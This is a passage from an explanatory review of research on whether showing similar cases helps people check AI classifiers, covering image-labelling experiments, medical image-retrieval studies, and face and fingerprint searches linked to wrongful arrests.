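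The neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answers. In the last round of 20 photographs, the group shown neighbours predicted 14.3 answers correctly on average, compared with 12.8 in the group without them. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so 14.3 is only slightly better than the score someone would have got by always predicting that the classifier would be right.

But participants who saw neighbours became worse at recognising baseball. They labelled 98.9 per cent of the photographs correctly in the first round, before any neighbours appeared, and 92.4 per cent in the second. The group without neighbours stayed at about 98 per cent. For one photograph, 56 per cent of the people who saw neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99 per cent of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the images as the classifier did. Learning the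 classifier's answer after each photograph may have encouraged this, but the feedback alone can't explain the decline, because the group without neighbours received it too and did not get worse.

The participants had nothing to learn from the neighbours about baseball, because they were right almost every time on their own and the neighbours often pointed to the wrong class. The experiment shows that similar images can lead people to mislabel something they can plainly see. It doesn't show how the participants would have responded to a wrong answer from the classifier, because they labelled each photograph before seeing the classifier's answer.

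### Does the power to contradict explain the results?

The table compares the experiments with the proposed explanation that similar cases help users if the cases can contradict the system's verdict, and mislead users if the system filters out cases that disagree with it.

| Experiment | Could the neighbours belong to another class? | Effect of the neighbours | Fits the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
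| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021, everyday objects and animals | No | More accurate judgements, mostly about wrong verdicts | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021, dog breeds | No | Less accurate judgements | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022, nearest bird photographs | No | Fewer wrong verdicts rejected | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022, birds with matched patches | No | More wrong verdicts rejected | No |
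| Casolin and colleagues, birds | For 2 of 12 birds, without labels | Less resistance to wrong suggestions | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, income and professions | Yes | More right answers despite wrong verdicts than with feature highlights | Yes |
| Glasgow and colleagues, baseball | Yes | Better predictions of the classifier, worse labelling | Only in part |

The first exception shows that people can notice a contradiction without a contradicting label, as with the lorikeets. They can do this only if they know what to look for. Most don't with terns or terriers, so the panel looks equally convincing to them whether the verdict is right or wrong. The boxes in the bird experiment may have given people another way to notice bad matches that required less knowledge of birds.

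A contradicting label in a panel doesn't always help users spot a wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which found no evidence that examples improved decisions compared with feature highlights. Each panel showed two examples that the AI had classified correctly, one in the class it had assigned to the new case and one in a different class. Every panel therefore had one label that supported the verdict and one that contradicted it, whether or not the verdict was right, so the labels couldn't help users spot errors. Differences in how closely the examples resembled the new case might still have helped.

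Casolin and colleagues report that examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive in another bird experiment, by Morrison and colleagues. Participants may have treated disagreement as a simple sign of whether to trust the AI instead of using the examples to check its answer.

A better explanation is therefore that neighbours help people catch mistakes when people can see a difference between the panels shown with wrong verdicts and those shown with right ones. The baseball experiment suggests that the neighbours must also provide information the person doesn't have. A journal editor judging who wrote a review is more like someone looking at terns than someone looking at baseball, so any warning of a mistake would have to come from the labels or from the classifier's record on similar reviews.

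This revised explanation fits the experiments partly because it was based on them. The experiments also differ in more than the choice of neighbours, including the task, the number of examples, the participants' background and whether the labels were visible. A direct test would give all participants the same cases with the same verdicts, but show half of them the nearest neighbours from the whole index and the other half the nearest neighbours from the predicted class only. No experiment in the table did this. The closest is the *PCNN* experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which neighbours from several likely species raised accuracy on birds from 54.55 to 64.58 per cent.

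Simulated participants might make it cheaper to explore such designs. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a prompt that asks a language model to play a participant in a reliance study. The model receives a census profile, the AI's prediction and the two nearest neighbours, each with its true label and the AI's prediction for it. This is almost exactly the panel that Chen and colleagues used, so their counts offer a demanding check on any such simulation. To match their human participants, simulated ones would have to miss most of the AI's wrong predictions when the AI had been right about both neighbours.

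## Experiments with doctors shown similar images

Lay participants usually know little about the birds or census profiles they judge, whereas a dermatologist has seen thousands of moles. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) report the largest experiment with doctors in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents (doctors in specialist training) or general practitioners.

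Participants diagnosed batches of 28 photographs, four for each of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles. They answered alone, then saw one of four kinds of help and answered again. The help was either a neural network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, its probability that the lesion was malignant, similar photographs that the same network had retrieved, shown with their known diagnoses, or how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

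The network's seven probabilities raised participants' accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent, but the similar photographs did not improve it. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds with the photographs and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They rarely enlarged the photographs, and did so less often as the test went on.

### A panel without a vote

The design of the panel probably explains much of this result. For every lesion, it showed the four nearest photographs from each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all. Four of them were melanomas whether the new lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole, so doctors could learn nothing from counting the labels. They could use the panel only by comparing the lesion with the photographs by eye, on an interface designed mainly for phones and tablets.

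In an earlier paper, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) retrieved the most similar photographs, whatever their diagnosis, and used the share of malignant ones to detect skin cancer. On three collections, retrieving 16 photographs gave an AUROC of 80.6 to 85.2 per cent, about the same as the network's own probabilities (81.0 to 84.7 per cent). Retrieving two gave 76.0 to 79.1 per cent.

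Retrieval could also identify diseases the network had never learned. When networks trained on three diagnoses were tested on a collection with eight, using the labels of similar images from that collection roughly doubled their average precision, from 0.184 to 0.368 for one network and from 0.198 to 0.403 for another.

Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues suggested that similar images might help clinicians more than a classifier's probabilities. A company that sells an image search tool for skin lesions funded their work. The 2020 experiment found that the probabilities helped more, but its panel did not include the vote that had made the similar images informative. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that another form of retrieval might still help.

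A later part of the study, with 155 participants, also tested wrong advice. When the network was right, the researchers sometimes rearranged its probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points from the ordinary probabilities and lost 6.3 points with the altered ones, and even the most experienced group did worse. This part used only probabilities, so it doesn't show whether similar images would also mislead doctors.

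### Large gains on lung scans

Some studies in radiology report far better results. *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) tested Similar Patient Search, a commercial product from Siemens Healthineers. The doctor outlines abnormal lung tissue on a CT scan, and the software shows similar images with their diagnoses from a database covering 79 lung diseases. One of the paper's eight authors works for Siemens.

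Three medical students in their final year and three radiology residents read the same 50 scans without the tool and again with it.

| Reader | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 18% | 84% |
| Student 2 | 28% | 82% |
| Student 3 | 44% | 90% |
| Resident 1 | 56% | 94% |
| Resident 2 | 56% | 90% |
| Resident 3 | 70% | 96% |

Readers could name up to three diseases, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. A stricter score that deducted points for extra diagnoses rose almost as steeply, from 128 to 366 out of 450 for the students, so longer lists don't explain the improvement.

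Everyone read the scans first without help and then with the tool two months later. They received no feedback in between, and two months of ordinary learning could hardly take students from 30 to 85 per cent. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the tool offered much more than similar images. It linked each disease to a textbook entry and let readers filter the results by clinical features such as smoking or infection. Each case came with a short patient history, so readers could filter by information that wasn't in the scan.

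The tool also made it easier to come up with the right name. Readers typed their diagnoses as free text, so a student who had never heard of Swyer-James syndrome, one of the 24 diseases in the test, could not have entered it without help. A list of lung diseases and a good textbook would also have helped. Pogarell and colleagues chose the test cases from diseases in the tool's database, so the right answer was always in it.

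Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested a prototype of the same product in *AI co-pilot* and found a much smaller gain. The paper's authors include employees of Siemens and of the textbook's publisher. Five residents read 50 scans without help, then read them again with the tool at least three months later. The average number of correct diagnoses rose from 9.2 to 16.8. In both readings, the residents had no patient history and chose from a list of 85 diseases, so they didn't have to recall the names. These differences may explain part of the gap between the two studies, but Haubold's residents also had less experience and read different scans.

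### Smaller gains when doctors can look things up

Radiologists normally work with references. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) tested the same Siemens product in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, but let two residents consult other sources throughout. On the same 14 scans, the residents together made 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 without the tool and 13 out of 28 with it. One improved from five to eight, while the other stayed at five. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, from 35.7 to 53.6 per cent, but the 53.6 per cent comes from a different set of scans.

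Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, studied a prototype from contextflow, a Vienna company listed among the authors' affiliations. Eight radiologists each read 27 chest scans without the tool and, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different scans with it. They could use other sources both times. Reading time fell by 31.3 per cent after statistical adjustment. The abstract also reports a rise in "overall diagnostic accuracy" from 34.7 to 42.2 per cent, but these accuracy figures cover only the readings in which a radiologist looked something up. The rise was not statistically significant.

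| | Looked something up | Did not | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 34.7% of 95 | 52.9% of 121 | 44.9% of 216 |
| With the tool | 42.2% of 154 | 58.3% of 60 | 46.7% of 214 |

Accuracy rose by five to eight points both for cases radiologists looked up and for cases they answered unaided, but by less than two points overall. This is probably because radiologists looked up many more cases when the tool was one click away. If these extra cases were easier than the ones they would have looked up anyway, but harder than the ones they still answered unaided, moving them from one group to the other would raise the average in both groups without adding any correct diagnoses.

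The cases this tool retrieved were also unlikely to contradict its software, because the software first picks the three most likely of 19 visual patterns and then searches for similar cases within each. The tool also links to articles on Radiopaedia, a reference site that radiologists often search by hand, so the links may have saved as much time as the cases.

Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) tested a design closer to the evidence panel, also on chest CT scans. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that eight physicians read each of 80 scans before and after seeing the three most similar ones. Their accuracy rose from 46.1 to 60.9 per cent. Agreement among them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Better agreement alone would prove little, because doctors who see the same three similar scans may make the same mistake.

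### Thirty-six radiologists and the eye socket

The most informative radiology study is *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (2025), in which Rumberger, Lim and colleagues built a search tool for MRI scans of growths in and around the eye. These growths are rare enough that most radiologists have little experience with them. Each of 36 radiologists read eight cases, four with the tool and four without, and half of them started with the tool. They could use Google, Radiopaedia and other references throughout. Six radiologists read each case, three with the tool and three without. A specialist who didn't know which readings had used the tool judged whether each diagnosis would have led to the right treatment.

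Radiologists were right in 91 of 144 readings without the tool (63.2 per cent) and 106 of 144 with it (73.6 per cent, p = 0.049). Average reading time was almost the same, at 260 and 257 seconds.

The paper puts more emphasis on a larger difference, between 55.9 per cent for readings that used only ordinary references and 70.6 per cent for those that used only the tool. This comparison has the same problem as the one in Röhrich's abstract. Without the tool, radiologists answered 43 of 144 readings without looking anything up, and the comparison leaves these out. With the tool available, they did so only 11 times, so the tool's figure probably includes more cases they would have recognised anyway. Comparing all readings with and without the tool avoids this problem.

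| Study | Readers | Could use other references without the tool? | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues, students | 3 | No | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues, residents | 3 | No | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 | No | 18.4% | 33.6% |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 | Yes | 46.1% | 60.9% |
| Böttcher and colleagues, same scans | 2 | Yes | 35.7% | 46.4% |
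| Röhrich and colleagues, all readings | 8 | Yes | 44.9% | 46.7% |
| Rumberger and colleagues, all readings | 36 | Yes | 63.2% | 73.6% |

### Why the results differ

The gains ranged from about 2 to 15 percentage points when doctors could use other references in both conditions, and from 15 to 55 points when they had nothing else to consult. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool should probably expect gains closer to the lower range, because its radiologists already have Google and textbooks.

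This doesn't explain why similar photographs failed to help with skin lesions. One likely reason is that the skin test had only seven possible diagnoses, all of which a dermatologist knows, while the eye tool covers 77 diseases. Even if its label is weak evidence, a retrieved scan can remind a radiologist of a disease they hadn't considered, and they can then read about it and check whether it fits. Böttcher and colleagues likewise suggest that including only a few common diseases limited the benefit in their study.

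But Choe and colleagues also tested only a few diseases, and their physicians improved by 15 points. The mix of labels may explain the difference, because three freely retrieved scans can all have the same diagnosis and so favor one answer, while the skin panel always showed seven diagnoses in equal numbers.

It may also matter who starts the search. In the skin experiment, the photographs appeared whether or not the participant was unsure. Böttcher's two residents had to run a search for every scan in one session and could choose when to search in two others. They rated the results as relevant to their decision in 39 per cent of cases when searching was required and 64 per cent when it was optional. But one resident searched for 12 of 14 scans in the first optional session and only 8 in the second, while the other searched for 6 and then 7.

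Selecting a region lets a doctor exclude parts of the image that don't matter, but if the doctor misjudges which parts matter, the search will be based on that mistake. Böttcher's readers selected regions differently on the same scans. One resident drew 2.3 regions per patient on average, while the other resident and an expert drew about one. The top result matched a pattern in the selected region 78 per cent of the time for the resident who drew more regions, 70 per cent for the other resident and 67 per cent for the expert. Each percentage is based on only 24 to 34 searches, so the differences may be due to chance. Region selection also doesn't distinguish the successful studies from the others, since the same Siemens tool produced both large and small gains.

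The evidence is mixed on whether less experienced participants benefit more. In Pogarell's study, students gained more points than residents, but the students had more room to improve. With the tool, students eliminated 79 per cent of their errors and residents 83 per cent. In the skin experiment, the least experienced participants gained most, but that result is for probabilities.

Reading times depend partly on what the search tool replaces. Haubold's residents, who had nothing to consult without the tool, took 22 per cent longer with it, although the increase fell to 7 per cent in the second half of the cases. In the eye study, the tool largely replaced other searches. Radiologists used Radiopaedia in 60 per cent of readings without the tool and 18 per cent with it.

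### SMILY and searches that a doctor can steer

Another response to irrelevant neighbours is to let doctors specify what kind of similarity they want. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a Google prototype that searches images of tissue from past patients. The three pathologists who helped design it over several months wanted to see similar images with different diagnoses. One described this as a safety net: "what else could this look like?"

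SMILY represents each image by 128 numbers and shows about 15 nearest neighbours per page. Pathologists can refine the results in three ways:

- They can crop the image, and SMILY searches with the cropped part.
- They can pick useful results, and SMILY averages the embeddings of those images and searches with the average.
- They can move a slider for a medical concept, such as fused glands.

To create a slider, users mark images that contain the concept. A simple classifier then learns the direction $v$ in which the embeddings of those images differ from others. Moving the slider by an amount $\lambda$ changes the embedding $q$ of the patient's image to

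$$q'=q+\lambda v$$

and SMILY finds the nearest neighbours of $q'$. A positive $\lambda$ brings up more images with fused glands and a negative one brings up fewer.

In two evaluations with pathologists, these tools made the retrieved images more useful for diagnosis and increased trust in the system without reducing accuracy. Cai and colleagues compared SMILY with a conventional search interface, so their finding doesn't show whether similar images improve diagnosis. More trust without a gain in accuracy is not clearly an improvement. However, some pathologists used the sliders to test how the search worked and to tell its mistakes from their own, which could help them notice bad matches.

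When a pathologist steers the search by picking examples, SMILY ignores the patient's own image and searches only with the average of those examples. If they are all high-grade cancers, most of the new results may well be high-grade too, whatever the patient has. The results show what such cancers look like, but their labels shouldn't count as evidence about the patient's diagnosis.

### When the search points the wrong way

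A tool can improve doctors' average accuracy and still mislead them when it retrieves the wrong cases. Suppose doctors are right 60 per cent of the time alone. Their accuracy rises to 80 per cent when the tool retrieves good neighbours, which it does four times in five, and falls to 30 per cent when it retrieves bad ones. Overall accuracy would still rise to 70 per cent, a gain about as large as the one in the eye study.

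None of the radiology studies above reports doctors' accuracy separately for cases where the retrieved diagnoses were mostly wrong. Böttcher and colleagues checked whether the top result matched a pattern in the selected region, which it did in 45 of 61 searches, but they don't say how often the residents were right in the other 16. Their expert rated the results as relevant for 27 of 28 scans, including at least three of the four normal ones, although the database contains no normal scans. A doctor's sense that the retrieved cases were useful is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy when the retrieved diagnoses are mostly wrong.

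Rumberger and colleagues say they did not evaluate the effect of confusing or irrelevant results, but they report accuracy case by case. Accuracy rose with the tool in 21 cases, stayed the same in 18 and fell in 9. In three cases, two of the three radiologists without the tool were right, but none of the three with it were. Such drops can happen by chance. If every reader had an even chance of being right, about 5 per cent of cases would show this pattern, or roughly two in 48. The researchers found no clear link between how well the search worked for a disease and how accurate the radiologists were.

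Misleading results are likely in practice, since Oosawa and colleagues found that scans can look alike to a reader and still have different labels. A study could measure the harm by giving some doctors poor neighbours on purpose. Hegde, Hipp and colleagues (2019) did something similar in *Similar image search for histopathology*. When they first evaluated SMILY's search, they mixed in results from a random search and didn't tell the pathologists which were which. The pathologists only rated whether the results matched, but the same method could test whether random or wrong neighbours change a diagnosis.

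These experiments also did not test whether a panel of similar cases can corroborate a classifier's verdict. In the skin experiment, doctors saw either the network's probabilities or the similar photographs. In most of the radiology studies, they saw neighbours without a separate classifier verdict. The contextflow tool named likely patterns, but then showed only cases with those patterns. The gains are evidence that similar cases can help doctors reach a diagnosis, but not that they help doctors judge whether a classifier's diagnosis is right.

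### Use in hospitals

Hospitals have been slow to adopt image retrieval tools. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image retrieval in radiology, reports that 48 per cent of European radiologists say they actively use AI, but mainly for tasks such as detection, classification and reporting. It also says that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology. However, the papers by Pogarell and Böttcher both describe the Siemens tool as commercially available, and the review cites Böttcher's paper. It may be more accurate to say that such a product has been on sale for several years but is not widely used. The review says that no retrieval tool is widely used for diagnosis in pathology either.

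Spada and colleagues attribute the slow adoption partly to a lack of databases with confirmed diagnoses, since even a very similar case can mislead if its diagnosis is unconfirmed. Similarity is also hard to define, because a radiologist diagnosing a tumour needs different matches from one tracking its response to treatment. Regulators in the United States and the European Union wrote their rules mainly for software that gives a yes-or-no answer, so it is unclear how they would approve software that returns a ranked list of cases. Retrieval also shows doctors real patients' images, and a rare disease can make a patient identifiable even after the hospital has removed the name.

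The review summarises a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which nine readers classified 100 scans for a pattern of lung scarring. Seeing the three most similar scans with their classifications improved accuracy and agreement. Like the other radiology studies here, it tested readers on stored scans. Spada and colleagues call for studies that follow new cases as they arrive at several hospitals, and for pilot deployments with continued monitoring.

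## Look-alikes in face and fingerprint searches

Police forces and passport offices use similarity search to identify a person rather than a diagnosis. Each retrieved record comes with a name, and normally at most one name can be right. Another patient's melanoma can be evidence that a new mole is a melanoma, but a photograph of another man points to someone who didn't commit the crime, however closely he resembles the culprit.

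### From a probe image to a list of names

A search starts with a probe, such as a frame from a bank's security camera or a fingerprint from a crime scene. Software compares the probe with a gallery, an index of faces or fingerprints from known people, and returns the closest records as a ranked candidate list. An examiner then decides whether any candidate is the person who appears in the picture or left the print.

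*First impressions matter*, a study of fingerprint analysis, describes fingerprint systems as "search aids, not 'identifiers'" and compares them to internet search engines. No vendor has claimed that its system can determine who left a partial print at a crime scene. The examiner makes that decision, so the value of the search depends on how well people can tell the right candidate from the others on the list.

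### Why a larger gallery returns better look-alikes

Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With $N$ records of other people and a false-match rate of $f$, the expected number of false matches is

$$N\times f=10{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=10$$

The table gives the same calculation for other galleries. Its last column assumes that the culprit is in the gallery and that the software always finds them.

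| Records in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance that a match picked at random is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 million | 100 | over 99.9% | 1% |

The same match from the same software can therefore be strong evidence in a small gallery and weak evidence in a large one. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every match is wrong. A stricter threshold would remove some false matches, but also some true ones.

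Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, note that algorithms are more likely to confuse people of the same gender, age and race. The wrong candidates on a list will therefore often fit a witness's general description of the culprit, so fitting it does not make a candidate much more likely to be the culprit.

Fingerprint databases have the same problem. Some hold tens of millions of prints. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* points out that as a database grows, a search becomes more likely to find the true source but also more likely to find a "close non-match", a very similar print from somebody else.

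### Comparing a candidate whom the software chose for resemblance

For most of the twentieth century, examiners compared a crime-scene print with the prints of people already under suspicion, or slowly searched card files by hand. If police suspected a man because a neighbour had seen him leave the building, his fingerprints could easily have failed to match, so a match was strong new evidence. A computer search picks a candidate out of millions because he resembles the probe, so a detective who then compares the pictures and sees a resemblance has learned little.

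Suppose a search of ten million faces returns the culprit and ten strangers, so each candidate has a 9 per cent chance of being the culprit. A detective then investigates one of them.

| What the detective finds | How often for the culprit | How often for a stranger | Probability that the candidate is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faces look the same, if the strangers were random people | 90% | 1% | 90% |
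| The faces look the same, when the strangers are look-alikes | 90% | 45% | 17% |
| The candidate's phone was near the bank at the time | 95% | 0.1% | 99% |

The detective is equally good at recognising the culprit in the first two rows. The comparison loses most of its value because the search has already removed the people the detective could have ruled out. A trained examiner may still notice details that the software missed, so looking again has some value. But the phone's location is much better evidence, because a stranger who resembles the culprit is no more likely to have been near the bank. This is the conditional independence that classifiers and neighbours often lack. If the phone had been somewhere else, the probability would have fallen to about 0.5 per cent. A fingerprint from the bank's counter could be equally useful if the detective compared it directly with the candidate's.

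Witnesses can make the same mistake. A police line-up normally contains one suspect and several people known to be innocent who fit the witness's description. If police found the suspect through a face search, he probably looks more like the culprit than the others do, whether or not he is guilty. A witness who picks him may only be confirming that the software found someone who looks like the culprit.

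The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties organisation, quotes a bank investigator's memo that shows this circular step. An alert based on face recognition had suggested Kimberlee Williams as the suspect in a bank fraud. The investigator then compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras, which, according to the memo, "resulted in the identification of Williams". The investigator presented this comparison as the identification, although the software had already suggested her because of her face.

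### How examiners judge candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people choose from such lists. They ran photographs from Australian passport applications through commercial software, which searched more than a million passport pictures. Participants saw each applicant's photograph with eight candidates and had up to 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant wasn't among them. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

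| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have been right half the time, slightly more often than the passport officers, but would never have caught a fraud. Years of employment made no difference to accuracy. The specialists did better because they picked wrong faces less often, but they missed the right face about as often as everyone else.

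Look-alikes seem to explain many of the errors. Participants made fewer mistakes in an earlier experiment, where people had chosen the faces from a much smaller collection. Ageing, which can make an old photograph of the applicant hard to recognise, is probably not the whole explanation, because participants also did worse on lists that contained no such photograph. White and colleagues conclude that searching an enormous gallery makes the examiner's task harder. They also found that participants were more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants than with Caucasian ones (52.3 against 48.1 per cent), the opposite of what most studies find. This may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more of them to choose look-alikes from.

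Real matches are also much rarer in practice than in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If reviewers found half of the real matches and wrongly picked someone from half of the other lists, only about one pick in 400 would be right. Reviewers would probably become more cautious as matches became rarer, but they would then miss more of the real ones.

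The order of the list can influence examiners too. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 lists, each with 15 prints to compare, during their normal casework. When a list contained the matching print, the researchers placed it at or near the top or bottom. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on it. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, even when the matching print was further down. The scores displayed with the matching prints had no effect.

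Examiners can reasonably look hardest at the top of the list if most true matches appear there, but their decisions then partly reflect the software's ranking. Citing both the top rank and the examiner's agreement in a report therefore counts part of the same evidence twice.

Howard and colleagues measured how a displayed verdict changes people's judgments about whether two faces match. They asked 376 volunteers whether the photographs in each of 12 pairs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no verdict. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the other label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

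| Label | Same person, judged "same" | Different people, judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers needed before they answered "same", but didn't make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. The effect was the same whether volunteers were told the labels came from a human or a computer. From these figures, a judgement of "same" has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 without a label and 2.9 after the label "same person", although that difference could be due to chance. Howard and colleagues suggest that the features that cause software errors may also mislead people, so real algorithms may cause more trouble than these arbitrary labels.

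*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them. The paper itself found, as its title indicates, that people rely more on the algorithm when they are in a hurry.

Other details on the screen can also mislead. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 lay people pictures of a perpetrator with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the perpetrator, but didn't choose him more often. In the other task, they randomly described one candidate as having a record of similar crimes, one as already in prison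 at the time of the crime, and one as having served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2 per cent chose the man with the record and 26.2 per cent chose the man who had been in prison.

A criminal record is particularly poor corroboration when the gallery consists of police mugshots, because everyone in it has been arrested before. The participants' errors would also have been hard to spot in a real investigation. In an ordinary line-up, a witness who picks someone known to be innocent has clearly made a mistake. Stewart and Kukucka point out that everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so no choice is obviously wrong.

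### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

After the train bombings in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its fingerprint database, and on 19 March its laboratory wrongly identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General traces the causes of the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

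The prints were unusually similar. Some of the ridge details that examiners used to identify Mayfield also matched the true source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, so part of the resemblance was real. The watchdog also blames "circular reasoning". Mayfield's print influenced what the examiners saw in the crime-scene print, and they then counted what they saw as evidence against him. They had marked points on the crime-scene print for the computer search, but reinterpreted some of them after comparing it with Mayfield's. They also relied on features that do not exist in Daoud's print.

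They also had explanations for the differences, including that the finger might have touched the bag twice. On 13 April the Spanish police reported a negative result, but the FBI laboratory did not re-examine the print. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness. On 19 May the Spanish police named Daoud, and the FBI released Mayfield the next day. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General counts his time in custody as 14 days.

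The watchdog concluded that too much faith in the computer search had not contributed to the examiners' error. That makes the case more worrying, because examiners can make this mistake without deferring to the software. The FBI's procedure also had another examiner verify the match, but a verifier compares the same two prints and can be misled by the same similarity.

### Robert Dillon's arrest

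The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) describes a more recent case, so far only from the plaintiff's side. Police ran a face search for a man suspected of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and arrested Robert Dillon, who lives in Fort Myers, on the other side of Florida.

The complaint alleges that the officer who applied for the arrest warrant left out five things he knew:

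- The image he had used for the search was of low quality.
- A licence-plate database indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident.
- The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, which a resident of Fort Myers could hardly be.
- Dillon had firmly denied the accusation.
- Dillon had distinctive physical features that differed from the suspect's.

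The licence-plate search tested the face match, and according to the complaint, the match failed. The result wasn't conclusive, since cameras miss cars and Dillon could have travelled some other way. But it gave evidence about where he was, which re-examining his photograph could not have done.

### Rules against arrest on a match alone

Police in the United States need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Some police policies now state that a face match alone is not enough. A policy template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) surveys similar limits in state law and proposes requiring police to get a warrant before using face recognition.

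In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky reached the same conclusion about arrests. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's finding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, was jailed after police in Florence arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge let Osorio's suit against the detective proceed and denied the detective automatic immunity at this stage, but has not decided liability.

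*Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now newsletter, 2026) adds that the search also matched the suspect to a different man's Facebook profile. If so, the detective had a clear warning, because at least one of the two matches had to be wrong.

In January 2025, a Cleveland judge threw out evidence from a search warrant in a murder case. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the face match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which can't establish probable cause by itself.

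Rules like these don't always change what officers do. The Florence police already had a policy that treated matches only as leads. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested a man named Killinger after a face match. According to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that the police department's liability now depends on how it trained its officers. A 2023 government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

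The rules also don't specify what counts as corroboration. A detective who compares the photographs, or shows the candidate to a witness, could claim to have more evidence than the match. A rule would protect people better if it required evidence unrelated to the suspect's appearance, such as a location, a purchase or a fingerprint.

### The case for using searches as leads

The search is a powerful source of leads, even though a match is weak evidence. In the example, it narrows ten million records to eleven people to investigate. Each is probably innocent, but phone records or a work roster might clear most of them quickly. Without the search, police might have no suspect.

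*Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) reports from the FBI's own tests that improved fingerprint matching lets examiners compare fewer candidates, and that the gap between the top two candidates' scores is informative. A large gap means that one record stands out from the look-alikes, which a high score alone doesn't show. For faces, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that modern algorithms are often much better than the average person. It finds that they can help people notice rare mismatches, although they can also bias them.

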